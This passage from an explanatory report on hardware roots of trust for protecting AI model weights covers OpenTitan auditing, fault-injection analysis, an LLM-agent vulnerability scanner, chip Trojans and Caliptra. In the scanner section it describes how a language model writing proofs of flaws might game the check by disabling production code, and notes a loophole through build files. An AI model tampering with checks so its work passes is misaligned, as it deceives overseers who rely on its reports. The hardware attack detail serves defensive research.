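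Earl Grey can guard keys, including one that wraps the data key for a weight file, but it is much too small to hold the weights. The build settings in Open Secura allow at most 448 KiB for the owner's bootloader, and a one-terabyte model is about two million times larger. The server's main processors still need the data key in their own memory to decrypt the file. Earl Grey also can't encrypt the weights in the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory, because it has no connection to that memory.

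## Auditing OpenTitan's source: tests, fault analysis and AI reviewers

Anyone can download the design of Earl Grey and look for flaws in it. OpenTitan has more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog, the language of both the RTL and most of its tests. The repository also contains the firmware, the documentation and a test plan for each block of the chip.

OpenTitan also publishes a *Lightweight Threat Model*, which lists the secrets to protect and three kinds of attacker: people with physical access during manufacture or use, remote attackers, and owners who experiment on one chip to develop an attack on others. It covers both side-channel attacks and fault injection. Reviewers need this document because whether code is flawed can depend on the threat model. For example, checking a signature just once is a flaw only if the attacker can make the processor skip the check.

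Rerunning the tests is harder than reading them because the main hardware tests use language features that, according to OpenTitan's *Design Verification Setup*, only commercial simulators support. An outsider with a license for one can reproduce a failed test exactly by using the same simulator version and the same seed, the number from which the test generated its random inputs. Without a license, an outsider can still simulate the chip with Verilator, a free program, and run OpenTitan's software on the simulation, which OpenTitan's *Getting started* recommends for newcomers.

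OpenTitan publishes test pass rates and coverage for each block, but according to its *Available Data*, only members get the results of individual tests, progress against each test plan and details of failures. Security blocks also go through an audit before the project signs off their design. Under OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions*, the sign-off checklist is confidential by default. Outsiders can therefore check the design, but they have to rely partly on the project's account of how well it was tested and audited.

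### What 90% coverage measures

Google reported in March 2026 that Earl Grey and its individual blocks had functional and code coverage above 90%, with more than 40,000 tests running nightly. Most of these tests feed a block random inputs within set limits and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For encryption blocks, the expected outputs can come from an independent software library. Coverage is a record of how much of the design the tests exercised, and it comes in several kinds:

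| Metric | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Line and branch | Parts of the RTL that ran |
| Toggle | Signals that switched both ways between 0 and 1 |
| State machine | States and transitions that the tests reached |
| Assertion | Built-in statements of intended behavior that the tests triggered |
| Functional | Situations from the test plan that actually occurred |

OpenTitan uses coverage to decide when it has tested enough. A low figure means that part of the design is untested, but a high one doesn't mean that the design is secure. Suppose a block should allow access only to addresses below a limit, and an engineer writes:

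```
if address <= limit:  allow
else:                 refuse
```

With a limit of 5, one test with address 3 and another with address 9 run every line and both branches, so code coverage is 100%. Only a test with address 5 would reveal the mistake. Functional coverage helps if somebody put "address equals limit" on the list of situations to test. But if the specification wrongly allows address 5, the tests will pass despite the mistake. If nobody thought to restrict access at all, code coverage won't reveal the missing check, because it only counts lines that exist.

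A single figure can also hide large differences between blocks. These are some of the results that lowRISC (2026) published for a run on April 20:

| Block | Line | State machine | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC (hashing) | 99% | 88% | 44% |
| Key manager | 99% | 86% | 69% |
| Life-cycle controller | 97% | About 62% | About 93% |
| OTP controller | 89% | 43% | 66% |

The run listed only a few dozen tests for most blocks, so it was probably much smaller than the one behind Google's figures and doesn't contradict them. But it shows that tests can run 99% of a block's lines and still miss more than half of the situations the engineers wanted to try.

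Protection against fault injection needs separate tests because ordinary inputs don't corrupt bits inside the chip. In OpenTitan's *Security Countermeasure Verification Framework*, testers force internal signals to wrong values, as an attacker would, and check that the chip raises an alarm.

### Attackers can read the same files

The main argument for openness is that buyers don't have to take a vendor's word for a chip's security. Google adds that they can review and test the design themselves, and have more than one supplier make it. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework* says that for high-assurance chips, "open source" has to mean "verifiable".

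Attackers can search the same files for weaknesses, and OpenTitan's threat model lists documentation and design data as part of the attack surface. But a good countermeasure must work even when the attacker knows all about it, a principle that cryptographers have applied to ciphers since the 19th century. The chip's design can therefore be public, though its keys must stay secret. For example, an attacker who knows OpenTitan's encoding of true and false still has to flip exactly the right eight bits. A closed design may not stay secret anyway, since a well-equipped laboratory can reverse-engineer a chip.

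This reply works for countermeasures the designers got right, but where they made a mistake, the source code saves an attacker the work of reverse engineering and may show exactly where to attack. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* recommends making all attacks about equally difficult, since a strong defense in one place is of little use if an attacker can easily get in elsewhere. Openness therefore helps the defender most when friendly reviewers find the weak places first, preferably before manufacturing begins.

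### Simulated faults before manufacture

*SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) describes such a review, carried out while OpenTitan's designers could still change the circuits. The researchers looked for places where an attacker could benefit from fault injection, including weaknesses that aren't visible in the RTL alone.

Before manufacture, a synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It also tries to shrink the circuit, partly by removing redundant parts. Protection against faults usually consists of redundant parts, such as a second counter that should always agree with the first. The program may remove the second counter because it makes no difference in normal operation.

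SYNFI is a program that works on the netlist, so it can detect this. An engineer chooses part of the circuit, its starting values, the expected result and the number of simultaneous faults. SYNFI makes two copies of the circuit and puts the faults into one of them by changing what a gate does. For example, it can replace a NAND gate with an AND gate, which gives the opposite output, or fix a gate's output at 0 or 1. It turns both copies into one logical formula and gives this to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver looks for inputs with the following effect:

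```
copy without the fault:  correct result, no alarm
copy with the fault:     wrong result,   no alarm
```

If it finds any, an attacker could use the fault undetected. If it finds none, the circuit withstands every fault of the kinds the engineer specified, at least from the chosen starting point.

The most serious weaknesses were in the AES encryption block, which had no protection against faults at the time. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and stopping early makes the encryption much weaker. Ten of the 18 possible single faults in the circuit that counts the rounds changed the count. Another single fault could make the block release a half-finished result to software.

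Nasahl and colleagues protected the round counter with a second counter that counts down, so the two should always add up to 10. After three of ten rounds, they should read 3 and 7. If a fault changes the 3 to a 9, the sum is 16 and the block raises an alarm. Using SYNFI, they then found no single fault that changed the count undetected from the starting point they tested. With two simultaneous faults, about 0.13% of nearly 35,000 combinations still changed it undetected.

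They protected the signal that releases the result with three copies of the control circuit, one of them with inverted outputs. No single or double fault could then trigger the signal early. Of the 35 million combinations of three faults, 0.02% succeeded, and testing them all took 38 hours on a 72-core server. The protection took much more chip area, from the equivalent of about 211 simple gates for the original control circuit to 909 for the whole control module with all its new safeguards.

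SYNFI also found a case where synthesis had weakened a countermeasure. Before a chip enters the RMA state, in which its creator can debug it, the life-cycle controller orders the flash memory to erase the owner's data. The designers encoded this order in four bits, all of which differ between "on" and "off". But the first and last bits are always equal, and so are the two in the middle. The synthesis program therefore kept only one bit from each pair:

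| | As designed | After synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| On | 1001 | 10 |
| Off | 0110 | 01 |
| Bits an attacker must flip | 4 | 2 |

The engineers fixed this by instructing the program to leave those bits alone. The signal that enables debugging needed the same instruction. Reading the RTL alone would not have revealed a problem with either signal.

The rest of the life-cycle controller did well. It checks the secret RMA token three times, and no single fault got past any of the checks. An attacker would have to flip seven specific bits at once to skip all three. One fault could stop the state-change counter from moving from 23 to its limit of 24, but this would give the attacker only one extra change.

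Nasahl and colleagues contributed their AES protections to the project, and the designers froze the chip's RTL the following year. SYNFI's guarantees cover only the blocks, starting points and faults that its users specify. It also models only the logic of gates, not their timing or physical position, so the finished chip still needs tests with real lasers and voltage pulses.

### Five agents and a 90-line threat model

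In November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues published a much broader kind of review. They ran their system, MJOLNIR, on OpenTitan, Caliptra and OpenPRoT. It uses language models as agents that read a project's source code, look for flaws and try to prove that the flaws are real.

A scan for new flaws uses five kinds of agent:

1. The *Project Expert* surveys the project and writes a summary of its start-up stages, its security rules and the deliberate oddities that look like bugs. It then answers the other agents' questions.
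2. *Source File Auditors* look for flaws, each in a single file, and can search the rest of the code when they need to.
3. The *Deduplicator* merges reports that have the same cause.
4. The *Adversarial Reviewer* tries to reject each report. It has to assume that any code it can't find is safe, and it may call a flaw exploitable only if it can argue this step by step from the source.
5. The *PoC Exploit Generator* writes a test that triggers the flaw (a proof of concept, or PoC) and runs it with the project's own tools. The Adversarial Reviewer then checks the result.

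Each agent also gets a threat model of at most 90 lines that lists what the project protects, which parts trust each other and what attackers may try. Many flaws in a root of trust can't be recognized without that information. For example, Caliptra's firmware once accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller was allowed to send them or whether the memory address they contained was permitted. An attacker could use this to read and write memory or stop the service. The code didn't crash or corrupt its own data, so it looked faulty only to someone who knew which callers were meant to have that access. OpenTitan also has correct code that can look wrong, such as its repeated checks and unusual values for true and false.

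To measure how much this background information helped, the researchers ran MJOLNIR three times on Caliptra's runtime firmware, the code that handles requests after start-up. The full system, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model, reported 24 flaws, and experts judged all of them real. Without the threat model, 16 of 21 reported flaws were real, and without the Project Expert, 20 of 25 were. When a single agent used the same model with a general security prompt, between 67% and 79% of the flaws it reported were real, depending on the setup.

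### Proofs against unmodified code

A language model that has to demonstrate a flaw might cheat by disabling the check that prevents it. MJOLNIR therefore accepts a proof only if it triggers the flaw through attacker-controlled inputs in unmodified production code. The rule exists because attackers can choose what they send to a root of trust but can't rewrite its code.

An ordinary program enforces the ban on changing production code. It marks a proof as unverified unless at least one test command ran and the agent changed only test files. The Adversarial Reviewer then rejects tests that replace the code in question with a stand-in or that would pass whether or not the flaw existed.

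These checks have gaps. For instance, build files count as test files, so an agent could use a build setting to switch off a production check. MacDonald and colleagues did not inspect every proof by hand, and they treat a successful proof as evidence for the project's maintainers to consider, not as conclusive.

A failed proof doesn't count against a finding unless it reveals a safeguard that the agents had missed. Some real flaws can't be demonstrated this way. For example, no normal input will show that a program lacks protection against fault injection. For RTL, the agents write tests for Verilator, so they don't need a commercial simulator, but these tests run individual modules rather than the whole chip.

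### Sixty-four confirmed findings, eight of them in OpenTitan

The maintainers of the three projects confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown and relevant to security:

| Code | Confirmed | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 37 | $7.62 to $180.03 |
| Caliptra firmware for its companion controller | 9 | $113.89 |
| Caliptra DPE (identities for other components) | 0 | $39.36 |
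| OpenTitan ROM_EXT | 3 | $47.34 |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey RTL | 5 | $146.16 |
| OpenPRoT services | 10 | $60.46 |

The 37 findings in the first row come from nine scans with three models. The researchers did not remove repeats between scans, so there are fewer than 64 different bugs. The other rows are single scans with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Caliptra's runtime firmware, Flash cost nearly six times as much per scan as the more powerful Gemini 4 Argon, despite a lower price per token, because it read over five times as much text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the cheapest but left only about one finding per scan.

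The two OpenTitan scans cost $193.50 in total. They produced eight findings, and the maintainers confirmed all of them. Seven had a working proof, including all five in the RTL. The RTL scan covered the chip's top level, which connects its blocks and includes the flash controller and the alert handler. Neither scan covered the code in the ROM.

A finding counts as "confirmed" if an attacker's input can violate one of the project's security goals, or if the code lacks a countermeasure that the threat model requires, even if nobody has broken a chip. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details until the projects have fixes, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the eight findings are. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the five RTL flaws are in chips already sold, because developers have kept changing the public code since freezing the production design in 2023.

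### Where the experts disagreed

Three Caliptra maintainers judged findings on the runtime firmware without knowing which system had produced them. At least two maintainers reviewed each of 56 findings, and they agreed only 51% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was -0.04. One maintainer rejected 32 of the 56 findings and another rejected 15.

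The maintainers mostly disagreed about what counts as a flaw. The stricter one required a flaw to be exploitable on its own, while the other gave more weight to missing countermeasures. The researchers settled the 26 disputed cases themselves and counted 20 as real. In five of the six they rejected, a maintainer had spotted a safeguard that a colleague overlooked. MJOLNIR's perfect score with Gemini 3.8 Flash includes six of the disputed findings. Without them the score would still be perfect, at 18 out of 18, but the total number of confirmed findings depends partly on how the researchers resolved the disputes.

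### Real bugs that the reviewer dismissed

A system whose reports are mostly correct can still miss many flaws. To estimate how many, MacDonald and colleagues scanned an older release of Caliptra's core firmware that had 34 known bugs. Developers fixed all of them after the models' training cutoff, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes.

| Known bugs | Total | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found with Gemini 4 Argon |
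|---|---|---|---|
| With a published vulnerability number (CVE) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Other security bugs | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Missing hardening, such as failure to erase secrets | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 17 |

The best single-agent setup found 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon, so the choice of model mattered more than MJOLNIR's additional agents.

With Flash, the auditors found 18 of the bugs, but the Adversarial Reviewer dismissed eight of them as false alarms or not exploitable. One of the eight was a way around secure boot that already had a CVE number. An attacker could change an image in memory after the firmware checked it and before the firmware used it. With Argon, the reviewer dismissed only two of 19. A reviewer skeptical enough to spare maintainers from false alarms will also dismiss some real bugs.

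Repeated scans find more issues because the models produce different results each time. Five Flash scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware reported 25 different issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. OpenTitan's code was scanned only once, with the weaker Gemini model, so it probably contains more flaws than the eight the maintainers confirmed.

### Why some flaws stay in the chip

The silicon creator can fix the three ROM_EXT flaws in chips that are already in use, because ROM_EXT is in flash memory.

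No software update can change the chip's ROM or logic. A factory forms every chip's transistors, wiring and ROM bits from a fixed set of patterns, which engineers derive from the RTL. The only full repair for a flaw in the ROM or logic is therefore to manufacture new chips and replace the old ones. MacDonald and colleagues cite flaws in the boot ROMs of Apple devices and the Nintendo Switch as precedents. Firmware can sometimes avoid a hardware flaw, for example by never using the faulty function. That doesn't help with a flaw in Earl Grey's ROM that an attacker can exploit during start-up, because the ROM runs before any code that the creator could update.

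The results are both encouraging and worrying for openness. For less than $200, a team using commercial models found eight flaws in public code that professionals had tested for years. The team members weren't complete outsiders, since four of the five did the work at Google and two had also worked on SYNFI, but other people can now do the same with the published tool. The eight flaws don't show that OpenTitan is less secure than its proprietary competitors, because nobody can run this kind of source review on a closed chip without its maker's permission.

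Attackers can also run the tool and repeat the scan with better models until they find a useful flaw. A thief who has taken a server with an Earl Grey chip needs only one, and any flaw in the chip's ROM or logic will still be there years later. Developers have an advantage only while they can still change the design. Three production projects now run MJOLNIR on proposed changes before accepting them, and it checked more than 800 changes in four months. Earl Grey 2 is still in development, so its designers can correct any of the five RTL flaws it would otherwise inherit.

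## Checking the manufactured chip: Fraunhofer's evaluation and what stays closed

The people and AI agents who reviewed OpenTitan worked on source files, but nothing in those files proves that the factory used them to make the chip a buyer receives. Someone could have changed the design on its way to the factory or at the factory. Such a change, called a hardware Trojan, could, for example, let any program on the chip read its secrets, including the signing keys that a weight thief needs to impersonate a server.

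Attestation wouldn't reveal the Trojan. The creator gives each chip its identity and certificate after the foundry has made the circuits, so an altered chip gets a genuine certificate. Its firmware hashes are also correct, because the Trojan changes the circuits and not the firmware.

### From source code to packaged chip

After writing and testing the RTL, engineers still have to turn it into a chip. lowRISC's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two more steps. In physical design, engineers translate the logic into a layout of transistors and wires. In tapeout, they send the final files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The table shows the process in more detail.

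| Stage | Who could alter the design | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | A contributor, or someone who breaks into the repository | Everything, by reading and simulating it |
| Netlist of logic gates | An engineer at the chip maker, or the synthesis program | Only a netlist that the outsider generates from the same RTL |
| Layout | The layout team, or an intruder who intercepts the file | Nothing, unless the chip maker shares the file |
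| Masks and wafers | A foundry employee, or an intruder in its systems | Sample chips under a microscope, given the layout |
| Packaged chip | Anyone who handles it before delivery | The chip's certificate, and samples as above |

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a single person with access to the layout files can alter them, and that the foundry's normal process then reproduces the change in every chip.

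Even at the first stage, a reviewer has to pick the right branch of OpenTitan's repository. The project now develops Earl Grey 2 on the main branch and keeps the design of the chip in today's Chromebooks on a separate branch, earlgrey_1.0.0.

### How synthesis can expose a secret

Synthesis, the step from RTL to netlist, can weaken a chip even without an attacker. SYNFI found a case where the synthesis program had removed redundant bits that protected against faults. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's pre-silicon security simulation and verification*, synthesis can also completely break masking, which splits secrets into random parts, because it reorders and merges operations as long as the final result stays the same.

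Suppose a circuit has split a secret bit y into two parts, y0 and y1, so that y = y0 XOR y1. It has to combine y with another bit, x, and uses a fresh random bit r to keep the parts separate:

```
as designed:         (x AND y0) XOR ((x AND y1) XOR r)
after optimization:  (x AND (y0 XOR y1)) XOR r
```

Both versions always give the same output, and the second needs one fewer gate. But the second version puts y0 XOR y1, which is the secret itself, on a wire, where it affects the chip's power use.

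OpenTitan's engineers therefore mark places in the RTL that synthesis must not rearrange. They then use CocoAlma, a free program from Graz University of Technology, to try to prove that the parts of a secret are never combined anywhere in the netlist. They also simulate the netlist with PROLEAD, a tool from Ruhr University Bochum that checks for statistical traces of the secret. In 2023, academic researchers analyzing the AES block with PROLEAD pointed out a possible weakness in the generator that supplies its random bits. The project replaced the generator before manufacture. A separate formal analysis found a weakness in the processor's lockstep protection, which the project also fixed before manufacture.

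The scripts for CocoAlma and PROLEAD are public, so outsiders can repeat these checks. By default, CocoAlma works on a netlist from Yosys, a free synthesis program. Repeating the default check therefore shows that the RTL can yield a safe netlist, but not that the netlist in the chip is safe. OpenTitan's partners have also checked one component of the AES block on a netlist from a production-style flow.

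### Beyond the foundry boundary

lowRISC said in *Announcing OpenTitan, the First Transparent Silicon Root of Trust* that it had opened virtually everything up to the "foundry boundary". Several important parts of the chip lie beyond that boundary and are proprietary and usually closed-source. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* lists analog components such as the entropy source and the sensors, the foundry's memories and power components, and vendor-specific software.

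The project's technical documents show where the open design meets the closed parts:

| Closed part | Its job | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| OTP memory | Stores the root key and life-cycle state | The open controller and a generic model of the memory |
| Flash memory | Stores firmware and seeds | An open wrapper that defines the connections |
| Foundry cell library | Supplies the logic gates | Generic versions for simulation |
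| Analog Sensor Top | Supplies clocks, power, random numbers and attack sensors | A specification of its behavior and connections |

OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* explains that the generic model lets people simulate the controller without the proprietary memory. The model can't show whether someone with a microscope could read the real memory cells.

The Analog Sensor Top matters most because much of the chip's security depends on it. If its random numbers were predictable, an attacker could work out the random values that masking uses. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* says that Nuvoton controls most of the block's countermeasures through the block's settings. On a production chip, the ROM copies those settings from OTP memory at every boot. The public code shows the copying, but not which sensors Nuvoton has switched on.

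Some documents are closed as well. In January 2026, lowRISC (2026) introduced cheaper membership tiers and listed what each one includes:

| Lowest tier | Material |
|---|---|
| Bronze | Full test reports |
| Silver | Integration and certification documents, advanced tool settings |
| Gold | Tapeout checklists, early reports of vulnerabilities |

Universities and nonprofits can join for free, but they have to negotiate what they receive. lowRISC also limits some of its fault-injection tools to Silver and Gold members. A company that builds a chip from the public files alone would have to redo much of the work described in the private documents.

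### Fraunhofer attacks the real chip

A laboratory can test a chip's resistance to attack without seeing the closed designs, because it measures how the whole chip behaves. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested engineering samples and production chips this way. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* assumes a very strong attacker with physical access and advanced equipment for side-channel and fault attacks.

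The staff first exposed the silicon die with chemical etching and precision milling. They then used photon emission to find the security-critical components. Transistors give off a faint light when they switch, so a sensitive camera can show which part of the die is active during an operation and where to aim a laser. This equipment is expensive, but a company or a state could afford it. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes a similar combination of photon emission and laser faults against a different chip, with a setup that cost about $250,000.

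Fraunhofer tested the Ibex processor core, the memory, the encryption circuits and the OpenTitan Big Number accelerator (OTBN), which does the arithmetic for public-key cryptography. For each part, it examined whether measurements could reveal a key and whether a fault could divert the program or the control logic. It had setups for lasers, electromagnetic pulses and high-precision side-channel measurements. lowRISC supplied special test firmware.

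Fraunhofer has published the scope and methods of its evaluation, but no individual findings or measurements. In their joint announcement, Fraunhofer and lowRISC say only that the evaluation "led to several hardening measures" and better tools, which will benefit future tapeouts and deployments.

Fraunhofer AISEC does not list those measures individually, so a buyer can't tell whether the laboratory ever extracted a key, or whether the chips now in Chromebooks include the improvements. Any change to the circuits requires manufacturing new chips.

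Such findings can be published, so that buyers know which protections failed and which held. Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, tested another open-source security chip. *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports that the team used a laser to bypass the signature check and run its own firmware, but the chip's hardware-backed storage still protected its secrets.

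Fraunhofer worked with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and TMCnet (2026) reported on June 9 that it has since joined the project as a security testing partner. Fraunhofer has more expertise and better access than almost any outsider, but it is now a member of the project, so other laboratories would have to confirm its future results independently.

### A catalog of more than 230 tests

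OpenTitan publishes the tools for doing so. lowRISC describes a catalog of more than 230 side-channel and fault-injection tests, with a program for the laboratory's computer and firmware for the chip. A test runs as follows:

1. The computer sends the chip its inputs, such as a key and a message to encrypt.
2. The firmware puts the chip into a known state and clears old alerts.
3. The firmware signals on one of the chip's pins just as the sensitive operation begins, so that the equipment records or injects a fault at the right moment.
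4. The firmware checks for corrupted values and new alerts, then reports back.

Some tests check a single detail, such as whether a fault can make a branch instruction take the wrong path. Others attack the finished cryptographic library that products use.

The easiest way to start is with an FPGA, a chip that users can configure to behave like another design. OpenTitan's instructions call for a small device that records power use and a particular FPGA board with room for all of Earl Grey. In one demonstration, the user turns off masking in the AES block and records two million encryptions, which would take about 40 minutes at the speed in OpenTitan's batch example. The analysis program then recovers the whole key in about 15 seconds.

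With masking on, the usual test compares two sets of power recordings, one made with a fixed key and one with random keys. If the sets differ statistically, the power use depends on the key, and an attacker may be able to exploit that. Users can't turn masking off on the real chip.

FPGA results have limited value for judging the manufactured chip. lowRISC found that small differences between FPGA builds can make measurements inconsistent, and it doesn't test fault injection on FPGAs because the results often don't carry over to manufactured chips. *Chypothermia* (2026), a study of attacks that freeze a chip, used a trimmed version of OpenTitan on an FPGA and connected the alert handler to the FPGA's temperature monitor. An experiment like this can test the open logic, but not how Nuvoton's closed sensors react to cold.

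Testing the real chip is harder to arrange. lowRISC says the chips from Nuvoton "are not open-market parts", although a laboratory could take one out of a Chromebook. Secure boot would then stop the chip from loading the test firmware without the owner's signature. The example in OpenTitan's *Penetration Testing Framework* signs the firmware for a test chip with a key in a cloud service, which outsiders presumably can't use. Fraunhofer says that third parties can reproduce its results because OpenTitan is open, but those third parties would need suitable chips, a way to sign the firmware, and the unpublished measurements to compare with their own.

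### Certification is still a target

A certificate would give buyers a formal judgment from an accredited laboratory. lowRISC is aiming for AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis in Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Fraunhofer's laboratory site is certified for work at the standard's top assurance level, but that certificate doesn't cover the chips tested there.

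In September 2026, Antmicro's *Nuvoton NPCR1 OpenTitan based secure MCU in Renode* (2026) still described Nuvoton's chip as "targeting" Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3. The FIPS target is Level 1 overall and Level 3, the second-strictest level, for physical security. A 2026 certificate in *NPCT7xx TPM2.0 rev 1.59*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, covers a different Nuvoton product.

Side-channel and fault tests are also a poor way to find a Trojan, because an attacker can design one to stay inactive until it receives a rare input. A chip with such a Trojan would behave normally in the laboratory, so finding the Trojan may require inspecting the circuits.

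### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well this works on four chips from different manufacturing generations, called nodes. Engineers name nodes by a length in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. Moos had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and their layout files.

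The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos changed the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. He made ten changes for each chip, and his colleagues had to find where the chip and its layout files differed.

A chip's logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. Filler cells with no function occupy the gaps between them. The altered file made it look as if someone had replaced some fillers with working cells and some working cells with different working cells.

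The team milled and etched each chip from the back until the lowest layer was visible, then took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. A program matched the pictures to the layout and examined every cell. To find added cells, it searched the areas where the layout showed only filler for vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the same cell type.

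| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | About 34 | About 23 | About 53 | About 36 |

The program found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by hand. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. The researchers expected cleaner samples and better microscopes to improve the results.

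### Cells that look the same

Better microscopes won't solve the whole problem, because some cells with different functions look alike. Dorschel and colleagues, including three members of the original team, re-examined the same pictures and compared cells of equal width but different function. Five pairs in the 28 nm library had identical patterns of vias, as did one pair each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. Most of these pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes on its input, and an inverter, which reverses it.

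An attacker who knows this can choose swaps that the pictures won't reveal. To demonstrate this, the researchers made layouts of Ibex, the processor core that Earl Grey also uses. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. Any program could then read protected keys or get around secure boot. The researchers simulated the original layouts but didn't manufacture the altered ones. They acknowledge that this simple Trojan would become apparent as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden. A Trojan that waits for a trigger would need many more swaps.

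The chip maker can remedy this before creating the layout by telling the design software to avoid look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the 28 nm look-alike pairs, the chip's area grew by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would no longer resemble the ones that belong there. The researchers expect look-alikes to be more common at smaller nodes, so the remedy matters for Earl Grey 2, which will use a newer process. Excluding these cells doesn't help against a foundry that alters a transistor's doping, the tiny amounts of added material that control how it conducts, because ordinary pictures don't show that change.

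### What a sample says about the batch

This kind of imaging destroys the chip, so nobody can inspect a chip and then install it in a server. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray methods that leave the chip intact need a particle accelerator to show enough detail. A buyer therefore has to inspect a few chips and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose the buyer takes ten chips at random from a batch of 1,000:

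| Altered chips in the batch | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

If an attacker changed the layout file or the masks, every chip made from them contains the Trojan, so checking a single sample is enough if the change is visible. Sampling works poorly against an attacker who swaps a few chips after packaging, for example in a delivery to one AI developer. The developer would have to sample its own deliveries, and at the speeds in the experiment, imaging ten chips would take one microscope 10 to 22 days.

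The buyer also needs the layout file, which contains the foundry's proprietary cells and memories. So for Earl Grey, only the companies that made the chip and anyone they give the file to can do a full comparison. Outsiders can still compare several chips with each other, which might expose a swapped chip but not a Trojan that all of them share.

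## Caliptra: an open root of trust inside data-center processors

An AI server contains CPUs, GPUs, network cards and storage controllers, each running its own firmware. Their makers used to design separate roots of trust with inconsistent security, so server builders added another on the motherboard to compensate. According to Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, confidential computing raised the requirement by making each chip prove that it is trustworthy.

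AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA responded with Caliptra, a single open design for all such chips, and published version 0.5 in October 2022. Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, said it provides cryptographic proofs about the hardware that protects confidential workloads. Chip makers are supposed to use the published code unchanged, so a fix for one company's chip is useful to the others, but a flaw may affect them all.

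Anyone can contribute code or build Caliptra into a chip, but the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the project. The founders also control the trademark.

### What a separate chip can't verify

Caliptra is on the same die as the processor it serves, so the chip can measure firmware after the firmware has crossed the wires on the board. A root of trust on the motherboard can check the firmware in the flash memory that a GPU starts from, but an interposer on those wires could supply genuine firmware for the check and altered firmware when the GPU loads it.

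Caliptra can also attest to settings inside the chip. The most important one for model weights is debug mode, which can let an operator read unencrypted data from any customer's workload. A GPU in debug mode could run the approved firmware, with the correct hashes, while someone read the weights through the debug port. A chip on the motherboard would have to rely on the GPU's own report that the port was closed. Caliptra makes the debug setting part of its keys and certificates, so a key service can withhold keys from a GPU with an open port.

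### From the fuses to a signed certificate

CHIPS Alliance describes the start-up sequence in its specification. In the simplest arrangement, called passive mode, it runs as follows:

1. Caliptra's hardware decrypts the seed of the Unique Device Secret (UDS), which is in the chip's fuses. It derives the first keys from the UDS and immediately clears it.
2. Code in Caliptra's ROM creates the chip's identity and opens a mailbox for messages from the surrounding chip.
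3. The surrounding chip sends Caliptra's firmware through the mailbox. The ROM checks signatures from the chip vendor and the chip's owner, and compares the firmware's version with the minimum in the fuses.
4. The ROM starts the *first mutable code*, the earliest part of Caliptra's software that the vendor can update. This code measures the *runtime firmware*, creates keys for it and hands over control.
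5. The runtime firmware answers requests from the surrounding chip.

Meanwhile, the surrounding chip goes through its own start-up. Each stage sends Caliptra a hash of the next stage before running it.

The key that decrypts the UDS seed can be shared by all chips of the same model or come from a physically unclonable function. The function is the specification's preferred option, because someone who takes apart one chip can find a shared key and use it against the others.

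The keys form a chain of the DICE type, with these certificates:

| Certificate | What it adds | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The chip's permanent identity | Chip vendor |
| LDevID | Random values that the owner can burn into fuses | IDevID |
| AliasFMC | First mutable code, debug state, owner's public key | LDevID |
| AliasRT | Runtime firmware | AliasFMC |
| DPE | Measurements of the surrounding chip | AliasRT |

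The LDevID protects against theft of the UDS before delivery. Someone at the factory could copy the UDS of a GPU bound for an AI developer, later build a fake GPU with the same permanent identity, and use it to request the weight key. To prevent this, the developer burns a new random value into the real GPU, registers the resulting LDevID, and from then on accepts only that LDevID. The thief doesn't know the random value, so they can't derive the new keys. The developer must register the real GPU under controlled conditions, because otherwise the thief could register the fake one first. Each chip can store two such values.

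Caliptra can also update its runtime firmware without a restart, which makes it important to know what ran earlier. Suppose version B has a serious flaw. A chip that went from A to B to C and one that went straight from A to C now run the same code, but an attacker may have exploited the first while it ran B. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative measurement as well as the current one:

```
A, B, C:   hash(hash(hash(start, A), B), C)
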